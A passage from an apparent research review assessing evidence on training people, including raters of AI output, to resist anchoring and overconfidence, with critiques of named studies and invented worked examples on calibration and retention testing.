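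The same gap weakens a finding from the team's first experiment, which covered other biases. The game in that experiment taught people to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the test covered six. Immediately after playing, people had improved as much on the three untaught forms (d = 0.79) as on the taught ones (d = 0.78). Morewedge and colleagues took this as evidence that the training generalised, but one would expect the same result if taking the first test had helped people with all six.

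Yoon and colleagues later ran the missing comparison for anchoring. They gave the test to 277 people in Boston before and after one of four treatments: playing *Missing: The Final Secret*, watching somebody else play it, watching the video, or taking a five-minute break. The break group did not improve, while all three trained groups improved a good deal, with a d of 1.06 for playing, 0.82 for watching someone play and 0.81 for the video. On the second test, each trained group also did better than the break group by at least 0.7 standard deviations.

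This largely rules out practice as an explanation for the immediate gains in Pittsburgh, but not for the 12-week result, because Yoon and colleagues did not test anyone again later. The Pittsburgh participants took their last test online, at a time they chose, and could have looked up some of the answers.

The game reduced anchoring more than the video did in the Boston trial, by about half a standard deviation, but not in the Pittsburgh trial. Both trials compared the same game with the same video and used much the same questions, so the difference between their results may be chance. The Pittsburgh trial had more people in these two groups (238 against 139), and there is no good reason to favour the later Boston trial over it. The evidence that an hour of play reduces anchoring more than half an hour of video is therefore mixed.

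The people who only watched sat at computers that mirrored a player's screen and sound from start to finish. They received no feedback on answers of their own, yet they did not differ significantly on anchoring from the players or from those who had seen the video. Those who watched a more biased player improved about as much as the others, so they probably weren't learning from the player's particular mistakes. They also heard the experts' explanations and the countermeasures in the reviews, which may explain most of their improvement. Feedback on one's own answers, the third of Fischhoff's procedures, may therefore matter less for anchoring than the game's designers supposed, though with 66 players and 64 watchers the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

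People who became better at recognising biases also tended to show less bias afterwards. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.42 in the video group, 0.35 among the watchers and 0.26 among the players, but the break group showed no such link. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training works partly by helping people notice when a bias might be affecting them. However, people who paid close attention would improve on both measures even if neither improvement caused the other.

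A five-minute break controls for practice but little else. The trained groups had just spent 30 minutes to an hour hearing that numbers in questions can mislead them, then answered a series of questions containing such numbers, so they knew what the researchers were looking for. The experiment shows that people can resist an anchor when they have just learned about anchors and the question has a familiar form, but a rater on an ordinary working day has neither advantage.

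### A lecture before the game

Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016) tested a different game in *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game*. The player is an intelligence analyst who directs a field agent and decides which information is free of bias. Before making an estimate, she must choose one of four answers to a question about the anchor. One answer is that the anchor fits what she is estimating, and the other three are reasons it doesn't.

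This is a variant of the "consider the opposite" technique. In an experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), which Lee and colleagues describe, car experts inspected a used car and estimated its value after hearing an asking price. Those who first thought of their own reasons why the price might be too high or too low were less swayed by it. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether ready-made reasons would also work, since choosing one from a list takes less effort.

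Researchers randomly assigned university students to a 14-minute slideshow, the game (up to an hour), or both, with the slideshow first. Of the 335 who began, 301 finished the training and all three tests, the last of them four weeks later.

In Lee and colleagues' trial, neither the game nor the slideshow significantly reduced anchoring on its own. The group that had both did better than the slideshow group at the immediate test, and better than either of the other groups after four weeks. Lee and colleagues write in the abstract that the game and the slideshow each reduced "cognitive biases" immediately, with effects that faded over four weeks, but that was true of some errors of representativeness and not of anchoring.

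Even this result is fragile. The main test of whether the three kinds of training differed on anchoring gave an F of 2.82, with 2 and 208 degrees of freedom. Lee and colleagues report a p-value of .031, meaning that if the three were equally good, differences this large would turn up about 3% of the time. But the correct p-value for that F is about .062, which is above the usual threshold of .05. Several other p-values in the paper are also half what they should be, as though the researchers had used one-sided tests. The degrees of freedom also suggest that the anchoring analysis included only about 210 of the 301 students.

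The study also measured anchoring with only one estimate per test. Students saw an irrelevant number, such as a height for the world's tallest tree, and then estimated a quantity from a picture. The first picture showed jellybeans in a jar, the second showed pennies in a jar, and the third showed water in a swimming pool. Results could have changed between tests because the picture changed, and there was no untrained group to show how large that effect would be, so only the differences between the groups are very informative.

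If the pattern is real, though, it is consistent with the results for *Missing*. That game teaches players about the biases through the experts' videos and the lessons in each review, whereas the game by Lee and colleagues opens with only a short description of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that players without this background could not tell what mattered among the controls, the story and the feedback. Alternatively, the group with both treatments may have done better because it received the same lessons twice and spent more time on them. Adding a group that watched the slideshow twice, or played the game twice, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

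### A workshop for software developers

Software developers estimate for a living, and clients give them anchors all the time, whereas students estimating jellybeans have no experience to draw on and nothing at stake. In one experiment, a client's guess that the work would take about two months strongly affected developers' estimates, even though the client admitted to having no experience with software.

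*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, 2018) tested a workshop as a remedy for anchoring. Of the 410 developers in the study, who came from 15 companies in seven countries, 118 first attended a workshop of two to three hours on biases in judgement. It covered anchoring, over-optimism, overconfidence and several other errors, with examples from psychology and an exercise that gave people some personal feedback. All the developers were later asked how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. Before answering, a randomly chosen half said whether it was more than 1 line per hour, and the other half said whether it was less than 200.

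Developers who had not attended the workshop gave a median estimate of 10 lines per hour after the low anchor and 100 after the high one. For those who had attended, the medians were 10 and 30. The anchoring index was therefore about 0.45 without the workshop and 0.10 with it. But developers who had just spent part of a workshop on anchoring still gave a median estimate three times as high after the high anchor as after the low one.

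Shepperd and colleagues report in their abstract that the anchors had an effect of d = 1.19, and that the workshop "substantially reduced" this effect (d = 0.72). The second figure measures how much lower the estimates were after the workshop, with the two anchor groups combined. It does not measure the anchoring that remained, although a quick reader of the abstract could conclude that anchoring fell from 1.19 to 0.72.

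The evidence that the workshop caused the difference is weaker than the evidence for the anchors' effect. Developers were not randomly assigned to the workshop, and the 292 who did not attend came from an earlier series of experiments. Some countries had no workshop participants and others had only workshop participants. The researchers excluded Nepal, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, where estimates were unusually high or low, and compared the remaining 272 developers. Of the four countries left, only Poland and Ukraine had developers in both conditions. The workshop participants may have come from companies where developers write less code per hour or give more modest estimates of how much they write.

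The workshop could also have made people more modest without making them less prone to anchoring. It warned them about over-optimism, and a developer who heeds that warning will lower her estimate. She has much more room to do so after a high anchor than after a low one, because an estimate can't fall below zero. General caution would therefore narrow the gap between the groups by lowering the estimates of the high-anchor group, which is how all the narrowing occurred. Adding an untrained group would not be enough to rule out this explanation. The researchers would also need a task in which caution and resistance to the anchor push the estimate in opposite directions, such as estimating how many hours a job will take after hearing a very high number. A developer who had only become more cautious would then raise her estimate, while one who had learned to resist the anchor would lower it.

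Shepperd and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the workshop and think it's quite possible that the effect doesn't last. They also cite Welsh, Begg and Bratvold's (2007) study of judgements in the oil and gas industry, in which greater awareness of biases reduced overconfidence but had no effect on anchoring.

### Resisting a number and making use of it

In all these trials, people did better on the test by moving away from the number they had been shown (the anchor), which is not the same as giving a more accurate estimate. On the numerical questions, Yoon and colleagues gave a score of 0 to an estimate equal to the anchor or beyond it. A correct estimate scored 1, and so did any estimate that overshot the truth on the side away from the anchor. Estimates in between got a proportional score.

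If the test had included Terry's question, where the anchor is 30 hours and the right answer is 11, someone who said 20 would have scored (30 − 20) ÷ (30 − 11), or about 0.53. Someone who said 2 would have scored 1, though both answers are wrong by nine hours. The rule makes sense for measuring anchoring, since a person who says 2 has not stuck to 30. But it cannot detect overcorrection, which matters here because the game had taught players to move further from the anchor than they thought they should.

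Lee and colleagues chose pictures without known answers and counted any distance from the anchor as an improvement. Shepperd and colleagues did not know how productive their developers really were. Most of the questions Yoon and colleagues used did have objectively correct answers, so they argue that their training made people more accurate. The scores only partly support this, because an overshoot of any size counts as perfect.

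The anchors in these tests were chosen to mislead, so moving away from them nearly always helped. A rater who moved away from every AI suggestion would make some of her verdicts worse, because some suggestions are right.

In two further experiments, Yoon and colleagues taught the opposite lesson, that averaging one's own estimate with somebody else's usually improves accuracy. Online workers estimated the weights of household objects, such as a teapot or a bar stool, from pictures. They then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. After ten objects, one group read a short explanation of why averaging helps, a second spent about five minutes watching a recording of a person averaging estimates with a calculator, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then judged ten more objects.

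Both lessons led people to give more weight to advice, and the two together had a larger effect than reading alone. In the first of these experiments, with 896 people, those who watched the recording weighted advice about half a standard deviation more than the untrained group did. In the second, with 494 people, the difference was 0.78 standard deviations.

The effect on accuracy depended on the advice. In the experiment with 896 people, the advice for each object was the median first guess from the other experiment. People often erred in the same direction as the crowd, so their first guess and the advice fell on opposite sides of the true weight in only a quarter of cases. Averaging every time would have improved about two-thirds of the estimates. Training increased the share of estimates that improved, but the overall gain in accuracy was not clearly larger than without training (p =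 .09 for watching and .06 for reading).

In the experiment with 494 people, a computer generated advice so that averaging it with a person's guess would always give an accurate answer. If a teapot weighed 3 pounds and someone guessed 5, the advice would be about 1, making the average about 3. The trained groups became clearly more accurate. Real advisers' errors don't reliably offset a person's own, so this result shows only that people can apply the averaging rule and that it helps when the errors cancel out.

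Yoon and colleagues call both kinds of training debiasing, and each succeeded by its own measure. Someone who took both courses would learn to move away from a number in a question and towards a number from another person. An AI score resembles both kinds of number, and neither course taught people to judge how closely to follow a particular adviser.

### The wider record

The trials of *Missing* are among the more encouraging in a large and uneven literature. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of such training in education, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that allowed a comparison of how often trained students and a control group committed biases, the pooled effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). The measure g is the difference between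 the groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. At 0.26, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones.

The pooled effect is much smaller than the effects in the table above, partly because those compare people with their own earlier scores and divide by a different standard deviation. The Boston experiment is a fairer comparison, and its trained groups beat the untrained one on anchoring by at least 0.7. The pooled effect is not an estimate for anchoring, because it mixes many biases, ages and teaching methods. It may also be a poor guide to how hard one bias is to reduce compared with another. Swaryandini and colleagues name representativeness as a bias that seemed difficult to overcome, yet Morewedge and colleagues recorded their largest gains on it.

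Swaryandini and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high or unclear in all 54 trials, so design flaws or gaps in reporting could have distorted the results. They also found some signs of publication bias, the tendency for trials with disappointing results to stay unpublished, which would make 0.26 an overestimate.

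## Feedback training against overconfidence

The standard remedy for overconfidence is practice with feedback, the third of Fischhoff's procedures. People answer a long series of questions, rate their confidence in each answer, and then see how often they were right. Their confidence usually moves closer to their accuracy. They may have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or they may have just learned to give lower confidence ratings.

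### One round of training

A trainee answers 200 questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. After each answer she writes down the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. The trainer then groups her answers by the number she wrote and counts how many in each group were right. In an invented example, she might get this table back:

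| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 70% | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 100% | 20 | 17 | 85% |

Her mean confidence is 75% and she got 66.5% right, so she is overconfident by 8.5 points. The table also shows that she is right 60% of the time when she says 60%, but only 72% of the time when she says 90%. The trainer advises her to write roughly 70% whenever she would have written 90%. Then she starts on the next 200 questions.

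The round has to be long enough to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck. If her 90% had been accurate, she would have got about 45 of those 50 answers right, and would almost never have got as few as 36 by luck alone. If she had given only ten answers at 90% and got seven right, she could have learned little from the table, because a perfectly calibrated person gets seven or fewer right about one time in 14.

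In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − resolution

Here p is the share of all answers that were right. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share right in each row, weighted by the number of answers in the row. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right in each row and p. It measures how well she tells her right answers from her wrong ones, and it is high when the answers she feels sure of are right much more often than the others.

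The trainee's score is 0.223 + 0.015 − 0.007, or 0.231. If she replaced each confidence rating with the share of answers that were right in its row, her calibration error would fall to zero and her score would fall to 0.216. Her resolution would stay the same because each answer would stay in the same row. To improve further, she would have to learn more about the subject or get better at judging which of her answers to trust.

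### The first session did most of the work

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people comprehensive feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. The trainees learned a good deal, but almost all of it after the first round of feedback. On questions of comparable difficulty, the 12 trainees' overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 and their calibration error from 0.015 to 0.005 (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980, *Reasons for Confidence*). A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

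The researchers never told the trainees the correct answer to any question, so the trainees can't have improved by learning facts. Koriat and colleagues infer from the speed of the change that the trainees learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. Psychologists call this kind of feedback performance feedback, whereas outcome feedback gives the correct answers. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, also found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence.

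The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This counts against the idea that people's feelings of doubt are accurate and they only put the wrong numbers on them. If that were the only problem, learning to translate feelings into numbers correctly should help with any question answered on the same scale. But Koriat and colleagues point out that the improvement did not carry over to tasks with the same scale and different content. They suspected that people also make mistakes earlier, when they weigh the evidence for their answer.

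### Writing down reasons against one's answer

Koriat and colleagues asked students and other volunteers to answer ten questions in the usual way. For ten more, the volunteers first had to list every reason they could find for and against each of the two possible answers, and rate how strong each reason was. They spent about three minutes on each question and got no feedback.

| | Usual way | With reasons |
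|---|---|---|
| Share right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Calibration improved about as much as it did with 11 sessions of feedback. This improvement accounts for a little under half of the fall in the Brier score. The rest came from more correct answers and better resolution, though neither change was statistically significant on its own.

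Everyone in this experiment answered the ordinary questions first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. In a second experiment with 200 people, the researchers found no sign that practice alone improved calibration. This experiment also used a much shorter exercise. After choosing an answer, one group wrote a single reason for it, another wrote a single reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote just a reason against its answer became significantly better calibrated, with calibration error falling from 0.015 to 0.009. Its overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, a change too small to rule out chance. People found the task hard, and the researchers dropped 11 of the 66 in that group from the main analysis because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour. The result held when they were included.

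Koriat and colleagues conclude that people think of supporting reasons without being asked, and neglect opposing ones. But on individual questions in their first experiment, confidence depended almost entirely on the supporting reasons. It had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. Having to look for counterarguments apparently made people less confident in general, but strong counterarguments did not lower their confidence more than weak ones.

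The exercise changes the task more than it changes the person doing it. A developer could build it into a rating form by having raters give one reason their verdict might be wrong before they state how sure they are. These experiments do not show that people would keep looking for such reasons without being prompted.

### The hard-easy effect

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later invited their former trainees back. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) compares 15 of them with 12 untrained people and with the eight experts whose overcorrection the Navy project described. All three groups answered the same 500 questions. The former trainees had a calibration error of 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group, which suggests that the training worked.

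The researchers were not convinced, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). They had sorted the questions in advance, counting a question as easy if the two populations, distances or dates it compared were far apart. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Even in the untrained group, 10 of the 12 people were underconfident on the easy half.

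The untrained group's confidence would therefore have been about right on average on a test where they got about 78% right, and the former trainees' confidence on one where they got about 63% right. The trainees got 68% right on this test, and 67% in their last round of training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff write that the trainees may simply have been lucky to get a test of the difficulty they were used to.

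They also measured how far people's confidence responded to difficulty:

sensitivity = (mean confidence on easy questions − mean confidence on hard questions) ÷ (share right on easy questions − share right on hard questions)

The ideal value is 1. The untrained group averaged 0.37, the former trainees 0.30 and the experts 0.60. The training lowered people's stated confidence without making them better at noticing which questions were hard.

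With a sensitivity of 0.37, people whose second test is 10 points easier will raise their confidence by only 3.7 points, so their overconfidence will fall by 6.3 points without any training. A second test about seven points easier would produce the entire 4.3-point fall that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff recorded in their training experiment.

Part of the hard-easy effect is arithmetic. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have attributed too much of it to psychology. On two-choice questions that everyone gets right, any confidence below 100% counts as underconfidence, and on those where people do no better than chance, any confidence above 50% counts as overconfidence. Overconfidence is also calculated as confidence minus the share of correct answers, so lucky guesses make a test look easier and the person less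 overconfident at the same time. Whatever the cause of the effect, a change in test difficulty can be mistaken for a result of training. Trainers can avoid this by using tests of matched difficulty and having an untrained group take both.

Feedback does sometimes improve discrimination. Baranski and Petrusic found that telling people after every trial whether they were right improved their resolution on difficult visual comparisons. Those comparisons are very different from judging whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound, but the result suggests that people can learn something from feedback on each item that they can't learn from a summary table.

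### A course that lowered everyone's confidence

A trial with Canadian intelligence analysts shows how trained people can respond to questions they find easy. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024), 70 analysts took a commercial online course of three to four hours. It included six practice tests, each followed by the correct answers and a performance summary.

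The course also taught two techniques. In the first, the trainee imagines a choice between two bets for $1,000. One pays if her answer is right, and the other pays if a wheel lands on a section whose size matches her stated confidence. If she prefers the wheel, she is less sure than she claimed and should lower her number. She should raise it if she prefers to bet on her answer, and keep adjusting until she has no preference. In the second technique, a premortem similar to the exercise of Koriat and colleagues, she assumes that her answer is wrong, explains why it might be, and revises it.

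About a week before the course and usually a day or so after it, the analysts answered two sets of 20 questions about city populations. In one set, they judged statements true or false and said how sure they were. In the other, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. The researchers had used an earlier group's results to match the tests given before and after the course.

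The analysts' ranges had been much too narrow, and the course helped a great deal (d = 1.17). On the true-or-false questions they were already underconfident, and the course made them more underconfident (d = 0.37). They answered 80% of these questions correctly before the course and 76% afterwards, so their confidence must have dropped by more than four percentage points. People who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. It would have looked highly effective if they had used only the ranges.

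Even the improvement with ranges should be interpreted cautiously. A range counts as right if it contains the true figure, however wide it is, and the course told people to start with extremely wide ranges, so people could score well with ranges too wide to tell readers much. The trial also had no untrained group, though repeating the test alone seems unlikely to have improved one task and made the other worse.

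Outcome feedback can also cause overcorrection. Arkes and colleagues (1987) first gave people a few practice questions, some of them harder than they looked, and told them the right answers. People were less overconfident afterwards, and Kelly and Mandel cite the experiment as a case in which feedback made people underconfident. A few misleading practice questions may teach people to expect more of them, which helps only if the rest of the test is also misleading. A developer who trains raters on a few especially deceptive AI errors runs the same risk.

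Lower confidence may also change how people use advice. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and remained highly overconfident. Less confident people might have used it more. But among the pathologists who worked with an AI system, those who had been less confident when working alone moved somewhat further towards its figures, including figures that were wrong. Training that lowers raters' confidence in general could therefore reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

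### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in IARPA-sponsored forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, ran the largest randomised test. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date, and could revise them until the question closed. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the effect of randomly assigning some of these volunteers to a training module of less than an hour.

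The module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases. In the first year, a second version taught people to question their assumptions and think through best and worst cases. The project used the original Brier formula, which counts the error on both outcomes of a question. Scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

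| Year | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario module | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The trained groups did significantly better every year, on real events not chosen to mislead them. Participants could pick their own questions, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared each forecast with the average for its question. However, the researchers left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer, so if the module put off some of the weaker forecasters, the trained groups would look better than they should.

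The result is limited evidence about feedback, because the untrained forecasters could see their scores too. In the second year, untrained people with a year of experience did no better than untrained newcomers (0.39 for both), and in the third year they did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33). The returning forecasters were not a random sample, so this comparison is rough. But a forecaster can learn from a score and a rank only that she did badly, and she would need a calibration table to see, for example, that she was right 72% of the time when she said 90%.

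Some of the benefit came from extra effort. In the third year, trained people averaged 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained people. Because the score averages the error over every day a question is open, people who revise their forecasts as news arrives have an advantage. Chang and colleagues estimate that more frequent forecasting explained a modest part of the effect in the first and third years, and no significant part in the other two.

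They also write that the training improved both calibration and resolution by reducing overconfidence, but they don't say how much of the gain came from each. Reduced overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. If a forecaster pulls all her numbers towards 50% by a fixed rule, her calibration may improve, but her forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't just as well as before. Better resolution requires better use of evidence. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to say which principle they had used. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past events tended to be more accurate, possibly because the method works or because questions with a good historical record are easier.

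### The pooled evidence

*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a 2024 preprint by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, pools 46 studies of training meant to improve metacognition, people's knowledge and control of their own thinking. The overall effect was g = 0.585, but most of the studies measured metacognition through people's own accounts of their thinking in questionnaires or interviews, which don't measure whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

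Only six studies measured bias in confidence, and their pooled effect was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.90). Five measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and their pooled effect was 0.33 (−0.06 to 0.71), so it could be zero. The pattern fits the older experiments, in which training changed how confident people were more reliably than how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With so few studies, though, the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

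Training with feedback had a larger effect (0.87) than training without it (0.39), but that comparison used the questionnaire and interview scores, and the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Zhai and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. They report a corrected overall effect of 0.571, but their method, robust variance estimation, accounts for related results from the same study and can't correct for unpublished studies.

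### Who gets the feedback that calibration needs?

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated people. The United States National Weather Service has attached probabilities of rain to its public forecasts since 1965, and its forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Kelly and Mandel list forecasters with experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors, all of whom get quick feedback and show excellent calibration. These people also have years of practice in one subject, so feedback may not be the only reason they are well calibrated.

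A forecaster who is well calibrated about rain will not necessarily be well calibrated about history or medicine. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research showing that skill at calibration does not easily carry over from one kind of judgement to another, and they found no link between their own analysts' calibration on two tasks about the same cities. Raters therefore probably need feedback on the kind of output they rate.

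Feedback is easy to provide when the output has a checkable answer, as with arithmetic, a figure copied from a table, or code that must pass a set of tests. It is harder when only an expert can judge the output, and there may be no right answer when the rater must choose the better of two poems. Developers can use the majority verdict of other raters as a substitute, but then the rater learns to predict her colleagues' verdicts. If they have all seen the same wrong AI suggestion, she will learn to be confident in their shared mistake.

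Even where right answers exist, they may accumulate too slowly. Suppose 5 in every 100 items have known answers and a rater states 90% confidence in a quarter of her verdicts. She would have to rate about 4,000 items before the 90% row of her table had 50 known answers. With a separate practice batch in which every item has a known answer, she would need to rate only about 200. The practice items should be about as difficult as her real work, or she will learn to adjust her confidence too much or too little.

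The table can also mislead when many verdicts depend on the same uncertain point. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a person who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that her guidelines count a missing citation as an error, and she marks 50 answers as wrong on that basis, each with 80% confidence. Her verdicts will be all right or all wrong, depending on whether she has read the guidelines correctly. Her table will show a large error either way, even though 80% was a reasonable confidence each time. She needs an explanation of the rule, which would settle all 50 cases, not advice to raise or lower her confidence.

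## Follow-up studies: how lasting effects are measured

A developer that trains its raters in January needs them to still be rating better in March. Most trials of debiasing training end on the day of the training, so they can't show whether the gains last. In psychology, retention is the part of a training gain that is still present at a later test. Scores also change for reasons unrelated to training, so retesting people is not enough to measure retention.

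### A retention test for a team of raters

Suppose a developer has 120 raters and randomly assigns 60 to a course on catching wrong AI suggestions. All 120 take a test before the course, just after it, and again 4 and 12 weeks later. Each test has 20 items with deliberately wrong suggestions and 20 with right ones. The items with right suggestions show whether raters have merely become suspicious of everything. The invented results below are for over-reliance on the wrong suggestions.

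| | Before | Just after | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, trained | 50% | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Over-reliance, untrained | 50% | 48% | 45% | 44% |
| Difference | 0 points | 18 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| Share of gain retained | | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Trained raters tested | 60 | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Untrained raters tested | 60 | 60 | 56 | 50 |

The share retained is the later difference divided by the difference just after the course. At 12 weeks it is 8 ÷ 18, or 44%.

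Without the untrained group, the developer would see over-reliance fall from 50% to 30% and then rise to 36%, and would conclude that the raters had kept 14 of the 20 points they gained, or 70%. But the untrained raters also improved, by 6 points, perhaps because they got used to the test or learned something from three months of ordinary work. The untrained raters have to take every test the trained raters take. If they took only the last one, they would lack the practice of three earlier tests, and the developer would mistake the effect of that practice for an effect of the course.

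The test before the course shows whether the two groups already differed. Random assignment makes them alike on average, but groups of 60 can easily differ by a few points. If the trained raters had started at 46%, half of their 8-point lead at 12 weeks would have existed before the course. Adjusting for first scores also makes the result more precise. If raters' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 0 to 16. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment narrows the interval to about 2 to 14.

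Without the test just after the course, the developer could not tell whether the raters had learned a lot and forgotten most of it, or learned only a little and kept it. The developer needs to know which happened to decide whether to give a refresher or improve the course.

The developer also needs four interchangeable sets of items. If raters see the same items again, they may remember the answers, and if the last set is harder than the others, they will seem to have forgotten what they learned. Trying the items out on other people helps match the sets for difficulty. Giving each set to a quarter of the raters at each test (counterbalancing) evens out the remaining differences. These steps are needed even if the study includes an untrained group, because on a set so easy that everybody catches the errors, trained and untrained raters would score alike however good the course was.

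By week 12, 15 trained raters and 10 untrained ones have dropped out, and those who stayed may be more diligent. To estimate how much this could matter, the developer can suppose that the 15 missing trained raters lost all benefit and would have accepted 44% of wrong suggestions, as the untrained raters did. The trained group's average becomes (45 × 36 + 15 × 44) ÷ 60, or 38%. The difference between the groups falls from 8 points to 6, and the share of the benefit retained falls from 44% to 33%. Even these lower figures may be too high, since the people who left may have been worse than average before they dropped out. The developer can check by comparing the earlier scores of those who left and those who stayed.

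### The independent evaluation of the Sirius games

Most trials of serious games come from the teams that built the games. Independent validation was a stated aim of IARPA's *Sirius* programme, and a group that included researchers from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory carried it out. *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017) reports the results.

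Gertner, Zaromb and colleagues (2016) built a test for the evaluation, which they describe in *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition*. They wrote more than 600 questions, tried them out on large samples of American adults, and assembled three forms of the test for each phase of the programme. They equated the forms, linking the scores statistically so that a given score means the same on each. An evaluator could therefore give people a different form before training, just after it and at the follow-up.

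*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), summarises the first experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, who divided 301 people among seven groups. Five groups each played a different game, one watched a video about the same biases, and one watched a video about something else. Immediately afterwards, all five games and the bias video had reduced bias, and three of the games had reduced it more than the video. The reductions were still there eight weeks later, when four of the games showed a larger reduction than the video.

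The second experiment had 325 people in five groups and retested the three games that had outperformed the video immediately after training in the first experiment. Two of them did so again, but none outperformed it after 12 weeks. The video taught the definitions of the biases better than the games did.

Most other follow-ups lack a comparison group like the people who watched the unrelated video. These people had learned nothing about biases, yet they were less biased after eight weeks than just after watching. Korteling and colleagues attribute this to practice with the test, though another possibility is that more of the biased people dropped out. Either way, bias fell less in this group than among the people who played the games, so the games had a lasting effect beyond whatever repeated testing produced.

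This weakens the earlier evidence that practice on the tests does not explain improvement. The untrained group in the Boston trial by Yoon and colleagues did not improve, but its members took both tests in a single sitting. The gain among people who saw the unrelated video appeared weeks later, after more testing. Practice could also explain part of the improvement on anchoring that Morewedge and colleagues recorded after 12 weeks, with no untrained group for comparison.

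Rhodes and colleagues added the scores for the separate biases into one. Korteling and colleagues suspect the goal was more statistical power, which was needed because the first experiment had only about 43 people per group. But the total doesn't show which bias improved. If training cuts two biases by 15 points each and leaves anchoring unchanged, the average of the three still falls by 10 points. Gertner and colleagues describe an overall score on their test as a collection of related measures rather than a measure of one underlying tendency. Even the different anchoring tasks correlated only weakly with one another.

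The total for the eight-week experiment may not have included anchoring. The Sirius programme covered confirmation bias and two other biases in its first phase and anchoring in its second, and Gertner and colleagues built a separate test to evaluate each phase. The 12-week experiment, in which no game kept its advantage over the video, is therefore probably the one relevant to anchoring.

### Playing once or twice

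A second training session might help if the effects of the first fade. In *Game-based Training to Mitigate Three Forms of Cognitive Bias*, Clegg, Martey and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 335 students to play a puzzle game once, play it twice, or watch a 30-minute video. Research on memory suggests that a second session helps most when the gap between sessions is 10–20% of the time people need to remember the material. For a test after eight weeks, that is about 6 to 11 days, and the students returned after 7 to 10.

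The game covered confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error and bias blind spot. The fundamental attribution error is explaining what people do by their character while neglecting their circumstances. Bias blind spot is believing that one is less biased than other people, so it is related to overplacement. The table gives each group's average improvement as d.

| | Once, just after | Once, 8 weeks | Twice, just after | Twice, 8 weeks | Video, just after | Video, 8 weeks |
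|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution error | 1.21 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
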